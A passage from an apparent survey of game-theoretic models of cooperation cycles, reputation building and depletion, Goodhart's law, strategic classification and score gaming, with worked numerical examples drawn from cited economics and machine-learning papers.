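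A player who cheats once saves the cost of 1. In the next round both defect, and the cheater loses 0.8. They then cooperate again, but in the worse game, so the cheater loses another 0.5. The total loss of 1.3 exceeds the gain, so cheating lowers the player's total payoff if β is above about 0.82. If the pair always played the better game, the loss would be only 0.8, and in the worse game only 0.3. The strategy can therefore sustain cooperation when the games change, although it would fail in either game alone. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Hilbe and colleagues had already studied memory-based strategies in games that move between separate states.

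Cooperation can also depend on whether players know which game they are in. Suppose the worse game lasts one round, whatever the players do in it. The strategy above then fails, because the cheater loses only 0.8. Players who can see the current game can punish for longer. After a round in which both defected, they defect once more if they are in the better game and cooperate if they are in the worse one. A cheater now loses 0.8 twice and then 0.5, and cooperation is again an equilibrium for β above about 0.82. Players who remember only the last round's choices and can't see the game can't use this rule. Kleshnina and colleagues find that such information helps cooperation in some games and hinders it in others.

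### When the game changes but nobody looks ahead

Moving to a worse game after defection can support cooperation even when agents lack foresight. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) models agents on a network, where each has k neighbours and either always cooperates or always defects. A cooperator gives up c on each link to give the neighbour a benefit, which is b₁ in the better game and b₂ in the worse. Two neighbours play the better game in the next round only if both cooperate in the current one. From time to time an agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with a slight advantage for those with higher payoffs.

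When the game never changes, selection favours cooperation only if b₁/c is greater than k. This is a demanding condition, since a network of students at a French high school had an average of 36 neighbours each. When the game can change, the condition becomes

b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

With 100 neighbours and two benefits that differ by an amount equal to the cost, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. At that threshold, the benefit in the worse game is only about 2 percent lower than in the better one. This small difference has a large effect because an agent receives it on every link with another cooperator.

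The threshold rises to 150.5 if the direction of the change is reversed, so that mutual cooperation leads to the worse game and one-sided defection leads to the better one. The game that follows mutual defection hardly matters. Su and colleagues also find that under two other rules for how strategies spread, cooperation can never win in a fixed game. When the game can change, a difference of more than 2c between the two games' benefits is enough to favour cooperation on a network of any density.

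These populations end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so they do not show whether memory would stop a cycle. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* addresses this by giving agents conditional strategies and a renewable stock. An agent cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the last round and with probability q if its partner defected. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, for example, a population cooperates 75 percent of the time. The strategies change slowly as mutants that have slightly different p and q and earn more replace the existing type.

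This system can still have stable oscillations, which begin at a Hopf bifurcation. In its equations, the two probabilities always rise or fall together, and (1 − p)² + q² stays constant as they change. From any starting point, the population therefore moves back and forth along a single curve, becoming more or less cooperative, much as the share of cooperators did in the earlier models. This may explain why memory doesn't rule out oscillations. The agents respond to their partners but don't consider where the stock is heading, and selection still favours the strategy with the highest payoff at the current stock.

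### Which cycles survive foresight

Foresight removes cycles that arise only because behaviour adjusts slowly. In the mirror-image game of Weitz and colleagues, the better choice changes when the stock passes one half. Agents who switched correctly and immediately would hold the stock at one half, with a third of them cooperating. The stock overshoots because agents copy strategies gradually. If agents can't switch quickly, foresight would still let them start switching before the payoffs reverse.

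Foresight can also remove cycles caused by late information. A crew with an old fish count can calculate the current stock if it knows the later catches and how fast the fish breed. This works only as well as the crew can predict breeding, so it would still learn late about unexpectedly good or bad years.

Cycles can persist when agents want to do what others are doing. In the pollution example from Tilman and colleagues, holding back is best whatever the others do when cleanliness is below 0.5, and polluting heavily is best when it is above 0.6. Between these levels, each agent does best by matching the rest. If everyone expects the others to keep doing the same thing for as long as it is worthwhile, they all hold back until cleanliness reaches 0.6, pollute heavily until it falls to 0.5, and then start again.

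Every agent can predict this cycle perfectly, yet none has a better choice at any moment, because one agent among many cannot change the pollution or the others' behaviour. The swings are much narrower than those produced by gradual copying when the stock changes very slowly, but they do not die out. The agents could stop them by agreeing on a single switching point. If everyone held back when cleanliness was below 0.55 and polluted heavily when it was above, it would stay close to 0.55.

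## Reputation as a stock that is built up and spent

An agent's reputation is what others believe about how it will behave, based on its past conduct. Like a fish stock, it can be spent faster than it builds up. Suppose customers think a seller is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. An honest seller's goods turn out well 90 percent of the time, and a cheat's 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, one good purchase raises the chance that the seller is honest from 50 to 64 percent. One bad purchase lowers it to 17 percent, and the seller then needs three good purchases in a row to bring it back above 50 percent.

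A good reputation, like a full fishing ground, also makes defecting more profitable. But a reputation consists of other people's predictions. Customers leave a seller they expect to cheat them, whereas fish don't leave a bay because they expect heavy fishing next year. If everybody knew that sellers cheat once their reputation peaks, customers would seem to have no reason to buy at the peak, and the reputation would not be worth building. An explanation of cycles of trust and betrayal therefore has to hold even when customers understand the cycle.

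### Sellers with short records

Such cycles can survive if customers see only part of the past. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market where each new customer sees only the last few periods of a long-lived seller's conduct. An opportunistic seller gradually gains trust, even from customers who can see that it is opportunistic.

A small example shows how this is possible. Half of all sellers are always honest, and the rest are opportunists who value next month's profit at 0.9 of this month's. Each month a seller treats all customers honestly or cheats them all. If everyone buys, honesty earns the seller 1 and cheating earns 2, and both shrink in proportion if fewer buy. A customer gains 1 from an honest sale and loses 4 from a dishonest one, so buying makes sense only if honesty is at least 80 percent likely. Customers see the last three months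 but don't know how long the seller has been in business. One equilibrium is:

| Honest months since the seller last cheated | Customers who buy | What an opportunist does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 percent | is honest with probability 80 percent |
| 1 | 76 percent | is honest with probability 80 percent |
| 2 | 92 percent | is honest with probability 80 percent |
| 3 or more | all | cheats |

In the first three rows, customers know they are dealing with an opportunist, but they also know the seller is probably rebuilding a record. Buying and staying away are then equally good for them. Trust has to rise from month to month because the temptation to cheat grows with the number of buyers, and only the prospect of still more buyers can offset it. Once the record looks clean, the seller gains nothing more by waiting and cheats. Customers still buy from sellers with clean records because 85 percent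 of those sellers are the honest kind.

The opportunist in this example cheats about once every three months, and slightly more than half of its attempts to rebuild a clean record succeed. Customers who can see the old offence break even on average. The customers cheated at the peak of its reputation are those who arrive after the offence has dropped out of the record. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, which informed customers go along with and help inflate at the expense of the uninformed customers who come after them.

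This is the same reversing feedback as in the oscillating tragedy of the commons, but the market as a whole may not oscillate. If many sellers are at different stages of the cycle, average trust stays constant while each opportunist's reputation rises and falls.

Customers may also see little of the past because looking it up takes money or time. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, Liu (2006) finds that every equilibrium is cyclical in a wide class of such games. The seller builds a reputation in order to exploit it, then builds it again. Customers choose at random how much of the record to buy. This makes sense because sellers would behave if everyone checked thoroughly, which would make checking a waste, but they could cheat freely if nobody checked. In the version Liu published in 2011, the opportunistic seller waits to cheat again until even the longest search any customer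 buys would miss the last offence.

### Why a reputation fades when customers remember everything

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a noisy record doesn't keep sellers honest permanently, even if it is complete. In their example, a seller chooses high or low effort, and customers see only whether the result was good or bad. Low effort always earns the seller 1 more than high effort, and a customer's trust always earns the seller 2 more. The seller may be a committed type, who always makes a high effort, or a normal type, who does so only when it is profitable.

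The normal type must sometimes slack. If it always made a high effort too, customers could learn nothing from results about which type they faced, so a bad result would not change their beliefs. Bad results would then have no consequences, and the normal type would have no reason to make the effort. Because it sometimes slacks, customers learn a little about the seller's type from each result. This version of the argument assumes that behaviour depends only on the current reputation, though the theorem is more general.

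A seller can lose its reputation slowly. With the success rates from the start of this section, suppose customers know that a normal seller slacks in one sale out of ten. Its results are then good 86 percent of the time instead of 90. If customers start out thinking a normal seller is 90 percent likely to be committed, it would take about 550 sales, on average, for that estimate to fall to 10 percent.

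This is compatible with an older result that a patient seller can profit greatly from a reputation. That result concerns average earnings counted from the start of the business, and most of the profit can come before customers learn the truth. The two models of individual reputation differ mainly in what customers can see:

| | Liu and Skrzypacz | Cripps and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **How far back the record goes** | a few periods | to the beginning |
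| **What it contains** | the seller's actual conduct | results that depend partly on luck |
| **Long-run outcome for an opportunist** | trust rises and falls repeatedly | customers learn the seller's type |

The theorem of Cripps and colleagues also assumes that the seller's type is fixed, that the reputation is for something an opportunist would not do in a single sale, and that every outcome is possible whatever the seller does. Without the last assumption, a reputation can be permanent, because the first lapse would expose the seller and could end all trust.

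They conclude that a theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. A change of management could do this if customers can't tell whether the new manager is like the old one. Short records also do this, because old offences drop out of them, which restores the seller's stock of trust much as breeding restores a stock of fish. Without some such renewal, an opportunist can only deplete their reputation.

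### A bad name that outlasts the people who earned it

People also judge strangers by the group they belong to. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models a population in which clients see each member's record imperfectly, so they also rely on what they know about the group. A client can offer a member either a valuable job or a less valuable one in which cheating does less harm.

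The following numbers satisfy the model's conditions. Twenty percent of agents are always honest, 10 percent always cheat and 70 percent are opportunists. Each year a tenth of all agents leave and newcomers replace them. If an agent has ever cheated, a client has a 50 percent chance of finding out. The valuable job pays an agent 1 more a year than the other job, and cheating adds 0.3 in either job. Clients offer the valuable job only if they are at least 80 percent sure of honest work.

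If opportunists are honest, 94 percent of the agents with no known offence can be trusted, and clients trust them. An opportunist who starts cheating gains 0.3 a year but, from next year on, loses the valuable job half the time, an average loss of 0.5 a year. After adjusting for a 5 percent annual discount and the chance of leaving, this is equivalent to losing about 0.43 a year starting now. That is more than the gain, so the opportunist does better by staying honest. If all opportunists cheat, however, only 31 percent of the agents with no known offence are honest. Clients then trust nobody, so a clean record is worth nothing and opportunists have no reason to stop cheating. Either outcome can therefore persist in the same population.

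Now suppose an honest population has one year in which cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it:

1. The next year temptation returns to normal, but these agents have already spoiled their records. Further cheating does not make exposure more likely, so they carry on.
2. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but clients can't tell that they are new. Even if every newcomer behaved honestly, enough of the old offenders would remain to keep clients suspicious for ten years.
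3. A reward of 0.5 a year that starts in ten years is worth only 0.10 a year starting now, less than the 0.3 from cheating. The newcomers cheat as well.
4. Next year's newcomers face the same suspicion and make the same choice, and so do all later ones.

The corruption continues after everyone who took part in the first year has gone. A short crackdown doesn't end it, because newcomers who work honestly during the crackdown still face years of suspicion afterwards. In this example the crackdown would have to last at least seven years before staying honest could be worthwhile. Tirole presents this ratchet, in which corruption rises easily and falls with difficulty, as an example, not a general law. The ratchet depends on clients being unable to see how long someone has been working. A licence that showed its date of issue would let honest newcomers distinguish themselves from their elders.

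Better records can also do harm when a bad reputation is valuable to the person who has it. In Tirole's model of extortion, officials want firms to believe that officials will do nothing without a bribe. An official who once helped a firm for free would lose later bribes if other firms heard about it. Extortion can therefore persist only if firms are fairly well informed about officials' past behaviour.

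### Producers who overuse a common name

Consumers who buy an apple usually can't trace it to a grower. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treat the name that growers share as a common resource, like the fish that the two countries compete for. The name's reputation R moves towards the average quality of what the growers sell, at a rate set by how fast consumers learn, and the price depends on R.

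Suppose the price equals R, quality q costs a producer q²/2, consumers learn at a rate of 1 per year, and producers discount the future at 10 percent a year. A sole producer gets the whole benefit of better quality and chooses q = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. When N producers share a reputation, each gets only 1/N of the benefit of its own effort, so each chooses q = 1/(1.1N), which is about 0.45 for two producers and 0.09 for ten.

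If ten producers have been following a standard of 0.91 and the standard lapses, each producer's profit jumps from 0.50 to 0.90 a year, because they now sell poorer goods at a price that still reflects the old quality. After about eight months, profits fall below their former level, and they eventually settle at 0.09.

Nothing in this model reverses the decline. A sole seller who rebuilds a ruined reputation keeps all the profit from doing so, while one of ten producers keeps only a tenth. Quality in the example therefore stays at 0.09 however low the reputation falls. More generally, if producers base their quality only on the current reputation, R cannot cycle, for the same reason that two strategies with fixed payoffs cannot. Winfree and McCluskey likewise find a path that approaches its rest point without oscillating.

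Neither model of shared reputation produces cycles, but the reasons differ. In Tirole's model, a bad group reputation discourages honesty, which keeps the reputation bad, so the outcome depends on where the group starts. In the apple model, the group's reputation has only a weak effect on each grower's incentives, and a good starting reputation just delays the decline.

Washington apple growers share a reputation. The state's sticker shows where an apple comes from but doesn't guarantee its taste, and the grading system rewards colour, shape and size. Growers could also sell fruit stored since the previous year as fresh. The industry persuaded the state to ban most such sales after 1 October, but a packing house sued, and a judge ruled in its favour in September 2002. An earlier study, using price data from July 1996 to November 1999, found that the apples' reputation was still positive but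 falling.

That fits the model, although three and a half years of data can't rule out a slow cycle. The data also don't show that the number of growers caused the decline. The model's remedy is a minimum standard for eating quality. Growers could instead threaten to cut their own quality if others cheat, but doing so would damage the reputation they all share, and such an agreement would be hard to sustain among many growers.

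### Helping those who have helped others

Reputation can also support cooperation between people who will never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a record of helping others. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) give everyone a public score that rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. Unconditional helpers help everybody, defectors help nobody, and discriminators help only those whose score is high enough. In simulations where mutation keeps introducing new strategies, the population cycles. Discriminators drive out defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replace discriminators, and defectors then return to exploit the helpers.

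A version with only two scores makes the mechanism exact. A person is in good standing if they helped at their last opportunity. Helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 5. Let z be the share of discriminators and g the share of people in good standing. Everyone gets the same help from unconditional helpers, but only people in good standing get help from discriminators. Compared with a defector,

an unconditional helper earns 5z − 1 more, and

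a discriminator earns g(5z − 1) more.

The discriminator's figure contains g because discriminators help, and so keep their good standing, only when they meet someone in good standing. The population's average lead over defectors is also g(5z − 1). Discriminators always earn exactly the average, and under replicator dynamics their share never changes. What happens to the others depends on whether that share is above one fifth:

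1. Above one fifth, defectors earn least and die out. Everybody is then in good standing, so discriminators help everyone and are indistinguishable from unconditional helpers. Their share drifts up or down by chance.
2. If it drifts below one fifth, a few new defectors can spread, and they replace the unconditional helpers.
3. Nobody is now in good standing. Discriminators refuse everyone and earn the same as defectors, so their share drifts again.
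4. If it drifts above one fifth, new unconditional helpers can spread and drive out the defectors.

Payoffs drive every step of the cycles between restraint and overuse of a resource. The reputation cycle depends largely on random drift, which becomes slower as the population grows, so a large community could stay cooperative, or uncooperative, for a very long time between changes.

The weak point is the scoring rule, which lowers a discriminator's reputation for refusing to help a defector, just as if the refusal had been selfish. Under a different rule, called standing, refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm one's own reputation, so discriminators can withhold help from defectors without losing any help themselves.

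This also stops the drift, provided people sometimes make mistakes. If 5 percent of intended acts of help fail, about 4.8 percent of a community of discriminators and unconditional helpers is in bad standing at any time. Unconditional helpers waste help on these people and discriminators don't, which gives discriminators an advantage of about 0.045 per opportunity to help. This small advantage is enough for selection to keep unconditional helpers rare, so defectors never get a chance to spread.

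Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched for other rules that work. They combined 256 ways of judging an act, based on what the donor did and both people's standing, with 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by other strategies. Under all eight, helping a good person counts as good, refusing to help one counts as bad, and a good person can refuse to help a bad one without penalty. They differ on, for example, whether helping a bad person counts as bad.

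These rules depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. If Ann thinks Carl is bad and Beth thinks he is good, Ann's refusal to help him looks justified to her but selfish to Beth, who may then refuse to help Ann. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models individuals who keep their own opinions of each other and sometimes misperceive what others do. Under these conditions, most of the leading eight were no longer stable, and even where one of them evolved, cooperation could fall considerably when errors were common.

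## Goodhart's law when several agents chase the same measure

A star rating is part of a seller's reputation, and strangers use it to make decisions, as they do with exam grades and credit scores. People who gain from a high number have a reason to raise it whether or not they improve what it measures.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular paraphrase in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

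Goodhart's original statement is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise after the money supply grows, so it limits the money supply to control prices. Banks and borrowers may then turn to kinds of credit that don't count as money, weakening the relationship. The paraphrase is about people aiming at a target, and it drops the word "tend", which makes a common problem sound like a certainty. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that the social scientist Donald Campbell worried about people exploiting a measure, while Goodhart worried that inferences about a system fail when the rules change.

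Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal behind it:

- Regressional: people with high scores are partly lucky. If ability and luck vary equally, applicants who score 2 points above average are only 1 point better than average.
- Extremal: the relationship holds in the ordinary range but not beyond it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than it was built for.
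- Causal: the person using the measure breaks the link. Students in the front row tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students there may not improve theirs.
- Adversarial: other people with different goals break the link. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Only the adversarial variant needs a second party.

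### Five failures with several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes five failures that can happen when several agents each pursue their own measure. Some involve a shared stock.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Shared stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidental steering** | agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't expect | two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars | yes, the current price |
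| **Coordination failure** | agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | scientists spend research time competing for a fixed pool of grants | no, if the pool is the same every year |
| **Adversarial misalignment** | one agent exploits gaps in another's model | a chess program picks the openings its opponent plays worst | no |
| **Input spoofing and filtering** | an agent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | a seller posts fake reviews | yes, readers' trust in reviews |
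| **Goal co-option** | an agent takes control of the system another relies on | an attacker changes the labels in a program's training data | no |

Two bots can drive up prices with very simple rules. If one always charges 1.25 times its rival's price and the rival charges 0.98 times the first bot's, both prices rise by 22.5 percent each round. A $50 book would pass $20 million after 64 rounds.

The chess program's opponent harms only itself by playing weak openings, but a fake review makes readers a little more suspicious of every seller on the site, including honest ones who join later.

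### A score as a common resource

An employer can rely on exam results only while most candidates earn them honestly. Imagine 1,000 applicants and 1,000 employers, each of whom considers one applicant at random. An employer gains 1 by relying on an honest result and loses 4 by relying on a gamed one. Gaming costs an applicant 1 and brings in 2 if the employer relies on the result. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

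When every employer relies on the exam, an applicant who starts to game it gains 1. Each employer's risk of meeting a gamed result rises by one in a thousand, an average loss of 0.005 for each employer and 5 for all of them together. As on Hardin's pasture, one person keeps the whole gain while the loss falls almost entirely on others. Here, though, employers can stop using the exam, which also removes the reward for gaming it.

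| | Employer relies on the result | Employer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant is honest** | applicant 0, employer 1 | applicant 0, employer 0 |
| **Applicant games** | applicant 1, employer −4 | applicant −1, employer 0 |

This is an inspection game, in which one side wants to cheat only if the other trusts it, and the other wants to trust only if the first is honest. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium. If applicants are honest, employers rely on the exam. Applicants then do better by gaming it, so employers ignore it, and applicants go back to being honest.

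Let y be the share of applicants who game the exam and w the share of employers who rely on it. If both sides gradually copy whatever has the higher payoff,

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(bw − c)

dw/dt = k w(1 − w)(q − y).

Here b is the benefit of gaming when every employer relies on the exam, and c is its cost. An employer who relies on the exam earns (1 − y) − 4y = 1 − 5y on average, so relying on it is worthwhile as long as the share of gamers, y, is below q = 0.2. Like ε in the earlier models, k sets how fast reliance changes relative to gaming. The stock in this model is reliance. Past gaming has lowered it, and its level determines the current benefit of gaming.

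At the interior equilibrium, y = q and w = c/b, so 20 percent of applicants game the exam and half of employers rely on it. Everywhere else inside the square, the system goes round in a closed loop, along which this quantity stays constant:

[y^q (1 − y)^(1 − q)]^k × w^c (1 − w)^(b − c).

Taking logarithms confirms this. The part with y changes at the rate k(q − y)(bw − c) and the part with w at the opposite rate, so their sum stays constant. The loops are therefore neutral orbits, like those of the mirror-image game.

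With k = 0.5, a small loop takes about 31 units of time. If the system starts with 20 percent of applicants gaming and 60 percent of employers relying on the exam, gaming swings between 7 and 39 percent and reliance between 40 and 60 percent. If reliance starts at 80 percent instead, gaming swings between 0.1 and 82 percent.

Neither side gains anything from the exam in the long run. The logarithm of 1 − w changes at the rate −k w(q − y) and returns to its starting value after each loop, so w(q − y) averages zero. Employers' total gain from relying on the exam is proportional to w(q − y), so it also averages zero. The same argument with 1 − y shows that applicants' gain from gaming averages zero. If every applicant were honest and every employer relied on the exam, each employer would gain 1. Gaming eliminates this gain, much as newcomers enter an open fishery until no profit is left.

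In this model, raising the cost of gaming increases reliance on the exam but doesn't reduce gaming. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.5, reliance rises from 50 to 75 percent, while the equilibrium share of gamers stays at 20 percent. Manheim lists several ways for evaluators to discourage gaming, including keeping a measure secret, choosing it after the fact and varying its weights at random. All of these reduce the expected reward for gaming, but in this model they too would make the exam more widely used without reducing gaming. Gaming would fall only if employers became less tolerant of it, for instance because they lost more from each mistake.

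As in the mirror-image game, small changes to the model can break the neutral orbits. If employers are slow to learn about gaming, the orbits widen. If gaming earns less as more people do it, perhaps because they compete for a limited number of jobs, the orbits shrink and the system settles.

### When the damage is permanent

In this model, the exam becomes informative again as soon as applicants stop gaming it. But leaked questions remain available, and people who have learned a trick can teach it to others. An extreme version of the model treats all damage as permanent. Employers then respond to the highest share of gaming so far, which replaces y in the second equation.

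Suppose 20 percent of applicants game the exam at first and 60 percent of employers rely on it. In both versions, gaming peaks at 39 percent when reliance has fallen to 50 percent, then declines because too few employers care about the results. When the damage is temporary, reliance falls to 40 percent and then recovers. When it is permanent, reliance drops below 10 percent about 23 units of time after gaming peaks and keeps falling towards zero.

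In the end almost all applicants are honest, but hardly any employers look at their results. Only a new exam could get employers to rely on results again. The two versions follow exactly the same path until gaming peaks, so nobody could tell from the record up to then whether the exam would recover.

### Rules that expect gaming

The employers in this model only react to gaming. An evaluator could instead choose a rule that allows for it in advance, which is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. First the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person sees the rule and decides whether to spend money or effort changing what the evaluator will see. The evaluator aims to judge people correctly by their original characteristics.

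Their example is a school that admits children according to how many books their parents own, because this number is correlated with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with unread books. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family and a book costs 0.05, so no family would buy as many as 40 books to get in. If the school wants families who originally owned more than 100 books, it should require 140. Those families will buy any books they still need to qualify, and the rest won't find it worthwhile.

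The school then admits exactly the right children, but a family with 110 books has to buy 30 more that nobody will read. The method also works only if every family faces the same cost. If some parents are willing to buy 80 books, no cutoff can separate them from families who owned more to begin with.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an evaluator can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples if the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For general costs, even finding a close approximation to the best rule can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily add words but loses income by removing a link, and calculated how spammers would respond to each filter rather than observing real responses. In these calculations,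 their filter did better than a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and with errors in the assumed costs.

Correcting for gaming doesn't stop it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who predicts people's outcomes from data they can alter. Suppose each extra point on some indicator raises a person's prediction by 0.5, and changing the indicator by *a* points costs *a*²/8. The person does best by adding 2 points, which raises the prediction by 1 and costs 0.5. Knowing this, the statistician subtracts 1 from every prediction, but people still add 2 points because each point still raises their prediction by 0.5.

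The predictions are now as accurate as they would be without gaming, and nobody gains from the gaming. But anyone who stops will get a prediction that is 1 too low, so they all continue. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that the statistician ignores the cost of manipulation and therefore gives the indicator more weight than is best for society. Halving the weight would halve the manipulation and cut its cost from 0.5 to 0.125 per person, though the predictions would be less accurate.

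This case also shows a limit of the inspection game. If everyone inflates their score by the same known amount, the scores still rank people correctly. Scores become less informative when some people game them and others don't, or when the evaluator can't tell how much people have gamed them.

### Whoever moves slowly leads

In these models the evaluator moves first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can adapt to it, so its designer should choose it with their response in mind. If the platform retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers need to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

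The slower side becomes the leader because the faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower one moves again. Ride-sharing drivers have led in a similar way by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logging back on.

Surprisingly, both sides can be better off when the agents lead. In one of the paper's examples, the platform predicts an outcome from features that agents can shift by up to B units, and agents want high predictions. With B = 2 and a true effect of size 1, the formulas give:

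| | Platform leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| **How far agents shift their features** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight the platform gives the features** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Agents' gain** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Platform's avoidable error** | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the platform leads, agents respond to a fixed rule, so they shift their features as far as they can. When the agents lead, they know that the platform will give less weight to features they manipulate heavily, so they hold back, as a fishing country does when it considers next year's stock.

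The platform in this example can't subtract a constant, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does, though that correction would remove the error altogether. But in a second example, where only people who deserve a low rating manipulate their features, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, both sides did better with the agents leading when agents had a lot of room to manipulate and at least half the population deserved a low rating. Otherwise, the order made no difference in the long run.

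The model treats the agents as a single player. This suits drivers who log off together, but not thousands of rival spammers. One spammer who holds back hardly affects how the filter treats everyone else, so each has little reason to hold back. A platform that reacts faster can therefore expect restraint only if its users have some way to act together. In the inspection game, neither side looks ahead, so a faster evaluator changes the timing and width of the cycle but doesn't make the applicants leaders.

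### Rating inflation in an online labour market

Online marketplaces let researchers measure how a score loses its meaning. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain this, but so could buyers who give more stars for the same service.

To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues used data on more than 5 million transactions in an online labour market over more than ten years. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the study, attributes at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in scores to lower standards, and some of the rest to raters being more satisfied.

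A change in the marketplace's feedback system provided another test. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. This makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to better work, because making feedback public changed how a bad score would affect the worker more directly than it changed the work.

In the model that Filippas and colleagues use to explain this, giving bad feedback makes the rater worse off, and what counts as bad depends on what future customers will infer from it. Raters who don't want to harm a worker therefore feel they have to give an above-average score, which raises the average for the next rater. If every new score is a tenth of a star above the current average, an average of 4.0 keeps rising until scores reach the five-star limit and no longer distinguish the best workers.

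Here the raters degrade the measure, not the workers. Each generous score protects one worker but makes everyone else's five stars slightly less informative. There is no obvious way to reverse this, because a rater who returned to the old standard would give a worker a score that customers now read as a warning. This looks more like the permanent version of the exam than the cycle. The marketplace got candid feedback again by asking for it privately, but that feedback also lost value once it became public.

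### Stock predictors after publication

Finance has a cleaner before-and-after comparison. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict which stocks would do well. For each one, they measured the return from buying the stocks it favoured and betting against those it didn't, in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

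Average returns were 26 percent lower in the second period, before publication, than in the first, and 58 percent lower in the third, after publication, than in the first. A strategy that earned 1 percent a month in the first period would have earned 0.74 percent in the second and 0.42 percent in the third.

The two drops probably have different causes. The first came in the second period, before the article was in print, so it may mostly reflect luck in the original patterns. Researchers are more likely to publish a predictor whose past returns happened to be high, so this would be the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on this effect, because some traders may have learned about a predictor before publication, when drafts often circulate. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictors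 from the research.

Those investors buy the stocks that a predictor favours, without falsifying anything, and their buying raises the price and leaves less profit for the next buyer. This fits Goodhart's original wording better than the paraphrase, because the investors weakened a regularity by using it, even though nobody had set it as a target. The profit is a shared resource, but losing it isn't necessarily bad for society, since prices may now reflect companies' prospects more accurately.

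The decline is also incomplete. Each trader earns less as others join in, so trading should stop growing when the remaining profit no longer covers its costs and risks. Consistent with this, McLean and Pontiff found that the remaining returns were higher for predictors that rely on risky or hard-to-trade stocks. In the inspection game, the same kind of crowding makes the system settle instead of cycling.

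### When gaming is real improvement

One objection is that effort to raise a score can also improve what the score measures. An applicant who takes extra lessons for a maths exam may get better at maths. The theory of strategic classification has mostly left this out. Hardt and colleagues count a rule as accurate only if it matches people's original characteristics, so accepting a child who read the new books and benefited would still count as a mistake. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that it and the studies it builds on all consider gaming.

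The exam model shows how much the objection changes. An employer loses 4 by relying on a gamed result, so the exam is worth using only if at most 20 percent of applicants game it. If preparing for the exam teaches applicants enough to cut that loss to 1, the limit rises to 50 percent. If preparation teaches so much that the employer no longer loses anything, relying on the exam is never worse than ignoring it, and the cycle disappears. All applicants end up preparing for the exam, and more than half of employers end up relying on it. The other employers have no reason to change, because relying on the exam gains them nothing once every applicant prepares for it. In the model, then, applicants' efforts to raise their scores are a problem only if employers would regret relying on those scores.

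The labour-market data give the objection some support, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole rise in ratings as inflation. If lower standards explain at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise, up to 55 to 65 percent could reflect better work or better matches between employers and workers.

It can also be a mistake to treat a high score as proof of improvement, because people can inflate a score without improving. Evaluators need a second result that people have no reason to inflate. For ratings, this could be private feedback. For the exam, it could be how well people do their jobs a year later, as long as the employer doesn't make that a target too.

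## Learning systems that change what they learn from

Employers in the exam model reacted to gaming that their own reliance on the exam had encouraged. Any person or program that fits a rule to recent data, acts on the rule and then refits it can get into the same kind of loop. The oldest economic example involves farm prices.

### Planting by last year's price

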